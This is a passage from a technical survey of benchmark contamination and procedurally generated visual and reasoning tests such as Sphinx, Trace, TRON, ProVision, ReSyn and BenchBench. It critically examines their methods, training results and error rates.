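The method can miss contamination if the new image looks too different from the old one to trigger the memorised answer. The researchers found eight such images in the RealWorldQA set and 17 in the MMStar set. The method costs less than $1.50 per 1,000 image descriptions. OpenAI's o3 model could also do the filtering. It kept 294 of the RealWorldQA images, 253 of which people had also kept.

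However, the redrawn test would be a poor replacement for the original. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA model's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.3% with the new images, so its results changed on at least 31.5% of the questions and fidelity can't exceed 0.69. After one pass of standard training on the original test, the model scored only 33.3% on the new images, so resistance is at most 0.64. The contaminated model tends to choose the memorised option, which is now always wrong. This makes the contamination easy to see, but the low score is a poor measure of what the model could do without it.

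### Changing the task

To avoid the drawbacks of editing questions, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model*, keep the image or video the same and change the task. Each model must answer a question, write a caption, propose a question, and judge whether a given answer is correct. A model that has memorised the answers should do well on the first task but not on the others, so they treat a wide spread between its scores as a possible sign of contamination.

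To test this, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on RealWorldQA's test questions and answers. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, behaved as they expected. Its question-answering accuracy rose from 58.8% to 96.2%, while its score fell from 88.5% to 85.2% for captions and from 70.8% to 63.4% for proposing questions. The standard deviation across its four scores rose from 11.1 to 11.8 points.

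The 7B model's accuracy also rose to 96.2%, from 63.3%, but the standard deviation fell from 13.3 to 10.3. Answering questions had been its weakest task, so training on the answers brought that score closer to the others. By Liu and Zhang's measure, contamination made this model look more general. Models they had not contaminated sometimes had a wider spread than the contaminated ones. MM-Eureka scored 45.2% for answering RealWorldQA's questions and 90.8% for captions, a gap of 45.6 points, compared with 32.8 for the contaminated 3B model's largest gap.

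The scores for different tasks aren't really comparable, because answers are marked right or wrong while an AI judge grades the captions and proposed questions. The researchers name VL-Rethinker as an example of such a judge, and it is also one of the models they tested. It had the highest caption score on RealWorldQA, though not on MME. The paper also lists the clean 3B model's accuracy on RealWorldQA as 58.8% in one table and 64.1% in another. This unexplained difference is larger than the model's drop in captioning after contamination.

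The experiment shows that memorising a test can raise one score by 37 points without improving related skills. But the researchers could see this only because they had the same model from before the contamination. Someone who sees just the final model can't tell whether one unusually high score comes from uneven abilities or a memorised test.

### Claims from after the training cutoff

He and colleagues tested how well recent material avoids contamination in fact-checking, where a model has to search for evidence and decide whether a claim is true. For each of their 901 claims from late 2025, they had a model write a fact-checking article from memory. GPT-4o-mini then listed the pieces of evidence in this article and in the one a professional fact-checker had written. A program matched the two lists one to one and calculated how much of the fact-checker's evidence appeared in the model's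 article.

A claim counted as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on all three measures of similarity, one for wording and two for meaning. This gave the range of 17% to 29% for the six models. To set the thresholds for meaning, two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 of the claims. At the chosen threshold, the two measures matched their labels on 75.6% and 82.2% of these, so the measures' result for any single claim is only a rough guide. Recent claims do help, though, since the six models' average scores on both measures of meaning were 6 to 11 points lower than on AVeriTeC, a benchmark whose latest claim dates from October 2020.

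Some new claims were about old events. One from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to let a walrus sleep. This happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC reported it. Other claims were new but easy to check against old facts. A claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028 is implausible to anyone who knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Such claims are a problem mainly if the test is meant to measure how well a model searches for evidence.

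He and colleagues then gave the models access to web search and had them check all the claims. Every model was 5.0 to 10.9 points more accurate on its potentially contaminated claims, and the difference was significant for four of the six. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Gemini 3 Pro also explored fewer new angles in their searches on these claims, which fits the idea that they had already learned what to look for. But claims about well-documented facts may also be easier to check, even for a model that hasn't learned those facts. The researchers compared claims from the same months and sources, with similar topics and styles, but this doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty.

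They also report that contamination changes which model comes first. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on potentially contaminated claims, while GPT-5.2 had the highest on the remaining claims. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough evidence). However, the set of potentially contaminated claims differed for each model, so these rankings compare models on different claims.

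A fairer comparison used only the 154 of the original 901 claims that were below all three thresholds for all six models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1 (55.9%), and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy (63.6%). Always answering "refuted" would have been 68.2% accurate, because 105 of the claims were false, but its macro-F1 would have been only 27%. Only 19 claims were true, so a few answers could change the macro-F1 ranking.

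## Sphinx and Trace: generators that also produce training data

At best, the updates that Sun and colleagues tested protect against a model that has seen the old questions. They don't help against a model that has trained on other questions from the program that generates the test, as GPT-3.5 did when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on DyVal problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made such training a common way to improve models.

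In RLVR, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This requires many questions whose answers a program can check. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) argue that human-written questions cost too much and that material from the internet isn't a reliable source. They released more than 100 generators of text puzzles, each with a program that checks the answers.

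Johnson and colleagues also intended CLEVR's output to be used for training, but the models trained on it were specialised, and anyone comparing them knew what data they had used. A general-purpose model may now train on the output of hundreds of generators, and its developer may not say which ones.

### Sphinx: 25 types of visual puzzle

*SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) generates visual puzzles for both testing and training. Its 25 task types cover geometry, counting, symmetry, sequences, transformations, paths and connected regions. The program builds puzzles from motifs (small drawings such as crescents and gears) and tilings (grids of squares, triangles, hexagons, rhombuses or circles). Each task is a rule that turns these into a question with one correct answer.

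For a shortest-path puzzle, the program:

1. picks a tiling, such as hexagons, and treats it as a graph in which neighbouring cells are connected;
2. blocks some cells and chooses a start and an end;
3. searches outward from the start, one step at a time, until it reaches the end or runs out of cells;
4. stores the number of steps as the answer, or −1 if no path exists, which is the case in about one puzzle in ten;
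5. draws the tiling and picks one of several wordings for the question.

The benchmark has 100 puzzles of each type. The best model, GPT-5, scored 51.1%, while people averaged 75.8%. The human figure is approximate because it comes from 32 sessions of at most 25 puzzles each, and participants had to count in their heads.

GPT-5 scored 14% on measuring a coloured line along the edges of a tiling, compared with 86% for people. It did better than people at counting the shapes within a figure (76% to 55%), but its mistakes on that task often began with misreading the picture. In one puzzle, six parallel lines between a top and a bottom edge form 15 parallelograms, one for each pair of lines. GPT-5 used the right formula but counted only five lines, so it answered 10.

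The newest models in the paper, both from late 2025, are Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 39.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 23.6%. Gemini's score is below that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much older and smaller model, so the settings or the way answers were extracted may have lowered it. There seem to be no published Sphinx scores for 2026 models, but GPT-5's score is probably out of date as a measure of current models. On Snorkel AI's *snorkel spatial*, a set of problems about a 2D grid world, GPT-5 scores 74% and GPT-5.4 scores 99%. This is only a rough guide to progress on Sphinx, because Snorkel's problems presumably have no images, given that its list includes text-only models.

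Alam and colleagues then used RLVR to train four small open models on 32,000 puzzles from 20 of the task types, keeping the other five types for testing. According to the paper, they chose the training puzzles for each type to maximise their minimum similarity to the test puzzles. That would favour close matches and make gains on the trained types easier to achieve, though they may have meant the opposite. Accuracy on new puzzles of the trained types rose by 11 to 17 points, but no model reached 50%.

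### Trace: separating the scene from the calculation

In July 2026, Sphinx's lead author followed it with *Trace* (Alam, 2026), a much larger generator. *Trace* defines 1,000 tasks in 11 visual domains, including charts, games, physics diagrams and 3D scenes. Each task combines a scene grammar, which sets the objects, relations and layouts that a picture may contain, with a task program, which calculates the answer. *Trace* has 277 scene grammars, each used in up to 26 tasks.

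Alam also uses this separation to decide what counts as a new task. Asking for the smallest value instead of the largest is a variant of the same task, but counting objects by shape and colour instead of by shape alone is a new task because the calculation is different. Counting tasks this way gives a more meaningful total than Task Me Anything's hundreds of millions of plans.

Everything in an instance comes from one shared state. In simplified notation,

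x = G(z), y = P(x, q), I = R(x), p = H(x, q)

where z is a random seed, x the state, q the variant of the task, y the answer, I the image and p the question. One of Alam's examples uses a board of cells:

1. The scene generator G lays out open cells, blocked cells and a marked start. This is the state x, which is still only data.
2. The task program P spreads from the start to every open cell it can reach by moving up, down, left or right. It finds four, so y = 4. Open cells that it can't reach stay on the board as distractors.
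3. R draws the board and H writes the question, both using the same x.
4. The model answers, ending its response in a fixed format that a program can read. The scoring program compares the answer with 4.

The reward is 0.95 × correctness + 0.05 × format, where each is 0 or 1. The program also saves the state and the random choices so that anyone can rebuild the instance. Automatic checks catch problems such as overlapping objects and poor contrast, but they can't guarantee a question is clear, so Alam also inspected samples from every task.

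Alam trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 64,000 instances, 64 from each task. On 2,000 new instances of the same tasks, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 41.05% for the 3B model and from 34.25% to 51.55% for the 7B model. The average score on 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.51 points for the 3B model, to 42.85, and by 4.06 points for the 7B model, to 51.99. The 7B model improved on all 24 and the 3B model on 21. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between runs.

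### TRON: new instances throughout training

A month before Trace, *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presented 520 environments, each consisting of a generator and a program that checks answers. TRON generates new instances on demand during training, whereas Trace's training set was fixed in advance.

Each environment has ten difficulty levels. At the easiest level of one geometry environment, the program picks two angles of a triangle, such as 55° and 70°, and computes the third as 180° − 55° − 70° = 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle marked "x". The hardest level requires a chain of four deductions. Once the model is accurate enough at one level, the program moves it up to the next.

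Before training, the researchers sampled 8,320 instances to look for blank images, faulty checking programs and near-duplicate environments, and rewrote 18 environments as a result. Training on TRON raised the average scores of three models on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points. On DynaMath, one of the ten, the gains were between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

### Three tests for a trained model

Three comparisons help to show what a model has learnt from training on a generator:

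- **New instances of the trained tasks.** The model can't have memorised the answers. It may have learnt to find shortest paths, or only what the boards look like, which answers are common and how to write them.
- **Held-out tasks from the same generator.** The rules are new, but the drawing style and the answer format are familiar.
- **Outside benchmarks.** Familiarity with the generator's pictures and wording should no longer help. General habits, such as ending with an answer that a program can read, still might.

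Sphinx has results for all three. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Training and model | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Sphinx, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Sphinx, Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.4 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Sphinx, Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Trace, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.6 | none held out | 3.5 |
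| Trace, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | none held out | 4.1 |

The held-out tasks improved much less than the trained ones, so most of the gain seems to be specific to the trained tasks. If the models had learnt only Sphinx's general format, both groups should have improved by about the same amount. The models may have learnt a real but narrow skill, or they may have become familiar with a task's usual pictures and answers. To tell these apart, researchers would need to keep the rule of a trained task and change its appearance and typical answers.

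The gains on held-out tasks may also overstate how well the training carries over to new rules. Much of the improvement came from one held-out task, counting small shapes inside or beside larger ones, which resembles a trained task about counting objects on stacked sheets. The average gain on the other four held-out tasks is only 1.5 to 2.5 points for three of the models, though 9.5 for Qwen3-VL-4B. With 100 puzzles per task, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

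Sphinx and Trace use different outside benchmarks, but Alam also ran a Sphinx-trained 7B model on Trace's 24 benchmarks. It scored 49.3, compared with 47.9 for the untrained model and 52.0 for the Trace-trained one. This suggests that training on more types of task helps, although Trace also used twice as many instances and a different training method.

#### Looks or skills

Yang and colleagues tested whether the training taught skills or only the look of the problems. They trained five copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, each on a single group of environments: mathematics, spatial problems, counting, patterns or diagrams. If the training had taught only the look of the problems, the copy trained on the group most like a given benchmark should have scored highest on it. This happened on only one of the ten benchmarks. The copy trained on mathematics even gained 20 points on a set of mazes, compared with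 16.7 for the copy trained on spatial problems. However, the scores suggest that the set had only about 30 mazes, so a gain of 20 points would mean about six more mazes solved.

The researchers conclude that skills carry over between kinds of picture. This is plausible, but all five copies also practised giving answers in a form a program could read. Either cause could explain why all five scored higher than the original model on WeMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics. On PuzzleVQA, a benchmark of abstract patterns, all five scored lower, including the one trained on patterns, and only the model trained on all 520 environments improved.

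### Skill or familiarity?

On a favourable reading, generated puzzles teach something general. Trace's gains support this because they extend to charts, science questions and photographs that its program didn't make. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) offers more direct evidence from Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had rarely used certain solution patterns correctly did so after training, even though the researchers had kept those patterns out of its training data.

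Other experiments found little transfer. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained vision-language models on jigsaws, rotated images and missing-patch puzzles. Training on one type improved that type but not the others, while training on a mixture improved all three. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained small language models to work out what characters in a story believe. The models improved on the kind of question they were trained on but not on a held-out benchmark, and small changes in the question format disrupted what they had learnt.

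Part of the gain on outside benchmarks may also come from learning how to answer. After Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on generated mathematics problems, its score rose 9.7 points on MATH, where the prompt included no solved examples, but only 0.5 points on GSM8K, where eight solved examples already showed it how to answer. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence.

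Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested the idea directly by letting every model practise before the test. Each model trained first on one question with its answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second step, it was rewarded for giving the answer most common among its own attempts. Before this practice, models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning beat the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished, though a model that had learnt from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

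The practice might teach some mathematics as well as the format, so the result doesn't prove that the fine-tuned models had learnt only the format. To check that the practice wasn't just fitting the models to the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, where the scores were nearly as high.

Training on a generator can teach a real skill and still make scores on that generator misleading. Based on Sphinx's results for trained and held-out tasks, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B would score about 41.9% on the whole benchmark, higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (39.9%) and Qwen3-VL-235B (41.3%), a model from the same family with nearly 60 times as many parameters. But training raised the small model's average on outside benchmarks by only 2.8 points, so its Sphinx score is a poor guide to its general visual reasoning.

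### What evaluators can do

#### Keep the test private

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which people design each task by hand, take this approach. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set, a semi-private set that has been exposed to commercial models through their developers' servers, and a fully private set for the final competition scores.

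Keeping test tasks private may not be enough to protect a benchmark. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation argues that developers can train on huge numbers of generated tasks that resemble the private ones, and believes that this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had learnt the format, but it could have done so from public tasks. The team that won the 2025 competition, with 24% on the private set, did rely heavily on generated training data.

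The benefit of such training depends on how closely the generated tasks resemble the test. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes 91,193 tasks generated to train open models for ARC-AGI-2. The two grids have the same shape in only 10% of these tasks' example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. Models fine-tuned for ARC solved about a third of the public evaluation grids but at most five of 30 held-out synthetic tasks.

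The third version consists of small games without instructions, and the foundation recommends private tests for it that differ from all public examples. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games but limits this conclusion to the public set, because newer models may have been trained on those games.

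Because Sphinx's code is public, a secret random seed would hide the test instances but not the rules behind them. A private generator with its own task types and drawing styles would hide both.

#### Hold out whole task types

Alam and colleagues did this with five of Sphinx's 25 types, but the code is now public, so other developers can train on all 25. For Trace, Alam and colleagues trained on every task, so the results can't show how well training carries over to new tasks within the generator.

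Developers can also leave out related tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that the Flan training collection excluded the MMLU benchmark and 44 related tasks. This gives better protection than removing only the test questions, but someone has to decide which tasks are related. Sphinx's two counting tasks show how easily a similar task can remain in the training data.

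#### Disclose the training environments

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks and publishes the method. Such checks look for copied or closely paraphrased problems, so they could miss a model's practice on thousands of new instances from the test's own generator. A more useful disclosure would name each generator, its version, and the task types and settings used in training. Evaluators could then choose tasks that the model hasn't practised.

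#### Train every model before the test

Wang and Heckel's method can be used without knowing what a model has already been trained on, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most proprietary models. The resulting score measures how well a model performs after training on the task, while someone choosing a model may want to know how it performs without that training.

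## ProVision and ReSyn: automating the graphs and the generator code

Most of the generators described so far depend on handmade parts. GQA needed crowd workers to describe its photographs, and Task Me Anything needed researchers to write its 28 programs. VLB and KBE-DME used models only to rewrite or extend existing questions. Other researchers have tried using models to make the parts of the generator itself, starting with the scene graphs.

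### ProVision: scene graphs without annotators

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *PROVISION*, generate questions about photographs that nobody has annotated. Some of them had also worked on Task Me Anything, but this time they wanted training data for vision-language models, not a test. Five models build the scene graph:

1. YOLO-World, an object detector, draws a box around each object and names it.
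2. SAM 2 traces the outline of each object.
3. A version of LLaVA-1.5-13B, fine-tuned for this job, sees each object as a cropped picture with its name and lists attributes such as colour or shape.
4. A fine-tuned version of Osprey describes the relation between each pair of objects. The program replaces this description with the closest entry in a fixed list of relations.
5. Depth Anything V2 estimates how far each point in the image is from the camera.

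From here on, the method resembles GQA's. Twenty-four programs generate questions about a single image, such as how many objects of one kind there are or which of two objects is closer to the camera. Another 14 generate questions about several images, such as which one shows the most windows. The pipeline accepts any photograph, but people wrote all 38 programs and their templates, so it can generate only 38 types of question.

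ProVision generated about 6.5 million questions from 120,000 web images in the DataComp collection, and the rest of its 10 million from Visual Genome's human-made graphs.

#### How a detection error becomes a wrong answer

The programs treat the graph as ground truth, so they produce wrong answers when the detector or a human annotator misses an object.

To measure such errors, Zhang and colleagues inspected the attributes that their fine-tuned model gave to 200 objects and found 91.9% of them correct, compared with 53.1% for another model, CoCa. They report no similar figure for the objects, the relations or the finished questions. One of their example questions asks for the colour of the stone object to the right of the green arrow. The question and its answer depend on three attributes: "stone", "green" and "brown". If errors are independent, about 22% of such questions involve at least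 one wrong attribute, even when every object and relation is right.

Missing attributes may do more damage than wrong ones. The fine-tuned model listed only 1.13 attributes per object on average. One program generates a question about "the quantity of long kites", and it leaves a long kite out of the count if the graph records the kite only as blue. For another question, about how the kites in two images differ, the stored answer is that one is blue while the other is yellow and flying, but the blue kite may well be flying too.

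#### Training tolerates errors better than testing

Zhang and colleagues added generated questions to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The average was 56.6 without the new questions. When they added half as many questions as the original data contained, the best average was 59.0 for both human-made and machine-made graphs. When they added only 5% as many, the human-made graphs gave 57.2 to 57.8 and the machine-made ones 56.4. With another model, xGen-MM-4B, human-made graphs gave an average of 60.1 and machine-made ones 59.7. The photographs also differed, so the graphs may not be the cause of these small gaps.

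These results don't show that the pipeline could produce a good test. A model can learn from data with some wrong answers, but a wrong answer in a test's answer key penalises every model that gets the question right.

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to improve the descriptions during training. One copy of a model, the parser, turns unlabelled photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics into structured descriptions. Templates turn these into questions, and a second copy learns to answer them. Each cycle trains both copies, but the templates are written by people and stay fixed. The parser is also the checker, so it may approve its own mistakes.

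### ReSyn: a model writes the program

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of the generator's code, which people wrote for ProVision, but it works only on text. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes small Python programs called environments. Each has one function that creates a problem at a chosen difficulty, one that puts it into words and one that checks answers.

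One environment fills a grid with random numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The path with the lowest total goes down the left side and along the bottom, and adds up to 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24. The checking function finds this by computing the lowest total for reaching each square in turn. Claude never has to solve a particular grid, because a correct method works for all of them. For some puzzles, such as Sudoku, the checking function can check a completed grid by applying the rules, without needing a solution.

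The pipeline has five stages:

1. **Topics.** Claude looks at one problem from each task in two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench, and suggests keywords such as "Path Finding". The researchers add keywords about algorithms and remove topics that rules can't check. About 100 remain.
2. **Code.** Claude writes eight environments for each keyword.
3. **Review.** Claude judges the code and some sample questions. An environment must either check answers without a stored solution or use computation to solve something that is hard to do by hand. The questions must be clear and have no loopholes. Claude revises the environments that fail, and the system discards any that fail again.
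4. **Instances.** Each program generates problems at five levels of difficulty.
5. **Difficulty test.** Claude tries to solve the problems. The system keeps an environment only if the success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises.

Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived filtering. The difficulty test catches a checking function that accepts or rejects every answer, because the success rate is then the same at every difficulty level. But a function that goes wrong only on larger problems would look correct, because it would also make the success rate fall as difficulty rises. Claude wrote, reviewed and tried out every environment, so a misunderstanding could persist through all three stages. The remaining programs hardly ever crash, according to He and colleagues, but that doesn't show they are correct.

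#### What training on the programs achieved

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of the problems, using RLVR:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The paper describes the second gain as a 27% improvement, but that figure is relative. The gain is only three points, and always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt includes three solved examples, so such examples may provide part of what the model learnt in training. BIG-Bench Hard also supplied some of the topics. The gains in mathematics, on GSM8K and AIME, are better evidence that the training carried over.

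ReSyn also compares three ways of judging answers during training. The model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard when trained with a checking function, 74.9% with correct answers computed by code that Claude wrote, and 68.8% with answers Claude worked out in words. Nearly all of the benefit came from running code, although the researchers had expected checking an answer to be more reliable than solving the problem.

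The variety of environments seems to matter too. With the number of problems fixed at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25. Since 25 did better than 100, some of the difference probably depends on which environments the researchers happened to draw.

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) also automates the creation of families of logic problems. It focuses on problems with a unique answer, which a rule-based solver computes from the data behind the question.

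### Generators for pictures

When a question is about an image, the answer can also be wrong because the image doesn't show what the program assumes. Three 2026 projects that make training data get their answers in different ways.

Language models helped write and debug parts of TRON's 520 environments. Each environment computes the answer before drawing the image, so the answer doesn't have to be read from the image. Yang and colleagues tested whether each environment's checking program accepted the stored answer and rejected a fixed wrong one. This test finds broken checking programs but not wrong formulas. If the triangle environment subtracted the two known angles from 190° instead of 180°, it would store a wrong answer and its checking program would accept it.

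Some indirect evidence suggests that such mistakes are uncommon. Before any training on TRON, Qwen3-VL-4B matched the stored answer 72.8% of the time at the easiest level, which would be unlikely if many formulas were wrong. At the hardest level it matched 41.3% of the time, but we can't tell from this kind of audit whether the mismatches there come from hard problems or faulty ones.

*MM-Zero* (2026) leaves much more to models. It trains three copies of one model together: a proposer that writes a caption with questions and answers, a coder that writes code to draw the picture, and a solver that answers the questions. No fixed program computes the answers. If the caption mentions five circles and the coder draws four, the picture still renders, but the proposer's answer no longer matches it.

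*Spatial-Zero* (November 2026) has the same three roles but adds a geometric program that training does not change. This program checks each scene and supplies the answers the solver learns from. Scenes that fail the check are left out. The models can propose any arrangement, but presumably only questions that the program can answer.

### Graph2Eval: tasks for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching documents or clicking through a website. *Graph2Eval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates agent tasks from a knowledge graph, which resembles a scene graph but links pieces of information. For documents, the nodes include paragraphs, tables and the names of people or places. For websites, they include pages, buttons and forms, and an edge may record that a button opens another page.

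The program picks a part of the graph that fits a template. A comparison task, for example, needs two pieces of information. Website tasks follow patterns such as a search box, something to type into it and a button to press. GPT-4o then writes the task. In one task, the agent has to open the "Culture" section of a news site and find a particular article. People designed the templates and patterns, including 12 types of document task. The benchmark has 1,002 tasks about 16 documents, mostly papers on AI, and 317 tasks on eight websites.

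Chen and colleagues checked 100 pairs of nodes by hand and found 88% of the edges correct. They also had GPT-4o write tasks from the same material without the graph, and two people judged 500 tasks of each kind:

| | Documents, no graph | Documents, graph | Websites, no graph | Websites, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 74% | 95% | 62% | 78% |
| Solvable | 73% | 93% | 60% | 72% |

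The graph clearly helps. Without it, GPT-4o wrote website tasks that mostly stayed on a single page, and the multi-page ones were often unsolvable because it had no record of how the pages were linked. Even with the graph, 28% of the website tasks failed the solvability test. If the benchmark contains a similar share of unsolvable tasks, even a perfect agent couldn't score much above 72%. The paper reports an overall score of 69.2% for the best agent, but that agent's scores on individual task types imply about 61%.

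Because live websites change, GPT-4o also judges whether an agent has succeeded. It agreed with human judgments on only 88% of 50 attempts, so small differences between agents' scores are weak evidence that one agent is better.

### BenchBench: how good are models at designing tests?

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) test how well models design benchmarks. They summarise the topics and terms of an existing benchmark, and each model writes a new test from the summary. The test has to meet quotas for topics, question formats and five difficulty levels, and about a quarter of its questions should be deliberately tricky. The tests come in nine variants, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people believe).

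The designers wrote 16,669 questions. Automatic checks removed those that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer or broke the rules, which left 14,893. A panel of at least ten models answered these, giving 170,580 graded answers. Programs did most of the grading, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 22% that programs couldn't.

Six models designed tests for every variant:

| Designer | Discrimination | Items removed |
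|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Discrimination is the correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the other items. If it is close to zero, the item doesn't help separate strong models from weak ones.

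Designers with more faulty items tended to have lower discrimination (r = −0.62), and Zheng and colleagues suggest that many questions seem hard only because they are unclear. This is plausible, but the correlation comes almost entirely from GPT-5 mini, and is about −0.15 among the other five designers. The designers' ranking also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next, last overall, had the highest discrimination in Chinese computer science.

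Skill at answering correlated only weakly with skill at designing. The rank correlation was 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with only six models. The study therefore gives no good reason to choose the top-scoring model as the designer, though it doesn't rule out a strong link.

#### Harder questions failed more often

The checks removed 4% of the items at the easiest level and 20% at the hardest. They removed 8% of the ordinary questions and 19% of the tricky ones. Because the checks use the panel's answers, some of the removed questions may have been hard rather than faulty. Either way, automatic design has the most trouble producing questions that would challenge a strong model. The remaining items were often easy. In English computer science, for example, the panel averaged between 85% and 91% on every designer's test.

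Two people also examined a sample of 150 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%) of the 146 items that both rated. But they agreed on only one of those five, so the true rate is uncertain.

#### Do designers favour their own family?

In KBE-DME, GPT-4o came first on questions it had written. BenchBench shows no consistent advantage for models on their own family's questions. In English computer science, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on others, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on Claude's. Zheng and colleagues point out that one family may write harder questions than others do. A better measure would compare a family's lead over the rest of the panel on its own questions with its lead on the other families' questions.

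The study also provides little information about designing pictures. Some items are meant to be visual, but the item format can hold only an instruction about an image, not the image itself.

### Missing questions or wrong answers

Automation lets a generator cover more. ProVision can use photographs that nobody has annotated, and ReSyn produced over 400 types of problem from about 100 keywords. But with automation, more of the errors are in the answers. Gaps in a hand-designed generator are fairly easy to find. For example, Task Me Anything's list of question types shows that none asks what a sign says. Wrong answers are harder to find because the instances that contain them look like any others.

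Wrong answers in the benchmark can also favour some models over others. If a detector tends to miss small objects, the stored counts will be too low, and a vision-language model with the same weakness will score higher than one that counts correctly. Generating more questions doesn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

Errors are easier to find in ReSyn's model-written programs than in ProVision's model-made graphs. A mistake in a program affects every problem it generates, but a reviewer has to find it only once, and there are only 418 programs to read. Fully checking ProVision's graphs would mean inspecting all 120,000 photographs, since each graph affects only the questions that use its image. For a test, it therefore seems safer to have models write code that people can inspect than to have them supply the answers. This limits the test to questions that a program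 can settle, which is why He and colleagues had to drop some of their topics at the start.

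## What hand design limits, compared across the cases

The table shows who or what supplies each part of an instance. "Program" means ordinary code, and "model" means an AI model.

| Generator | Scene description | Image | Question | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | program | program | people's templates | program | people, through the templates |
| GQA | people | photograph | people's templates | program | people, through the templates |
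| Task Me Anything | program or people | program, photograph or video | people's templates | program | user, by choosing plans |
| DyVal | program | none | people's templates | program | program, at levels people set |
| GSM-Symbolic | people | none | people's templates | program | people, by adding clauses |
| DynaMath | program | program | people's templates | program | people, through the seed questions |
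| VLB | none | existing image, edited by models | model, from an existing question | existing benchmark | people, by choosing the edits |
| KBE-DME | model | photograph | model | model | program, by adding facts |
| Sphinx and Trace | program | program | people's templates | program | program, at random |
| ProVision | models | photograph | people's templates | program | people, through the templates |
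| ReSyn | model-written program | none | model-written program | model-written program | model-written program |

In CLEVR, DyVal and Sphinx, a program generates nearly everything in an instance, but people decided beforehand what kinds of questions it could generate. KBE-DME and ReSyn use models to loosen that restriction, at the risk of producing more instances with wrong answers.

### Cheap instances, expensive question types

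Once a generator works, another thousand instances cost little more than computing time. A new type of question takes human work. Task Me Anything has a separate program for each of its 28 types, and DyVal needs a new algorithm for every task. In their survey, Chen and colleagues propose a measure of scalability that misses this difference. In simplified form, it is

scalability = size of the new test / (size of the original test × cost)

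A generator that makes a million questions from one template would do very well on this measure.

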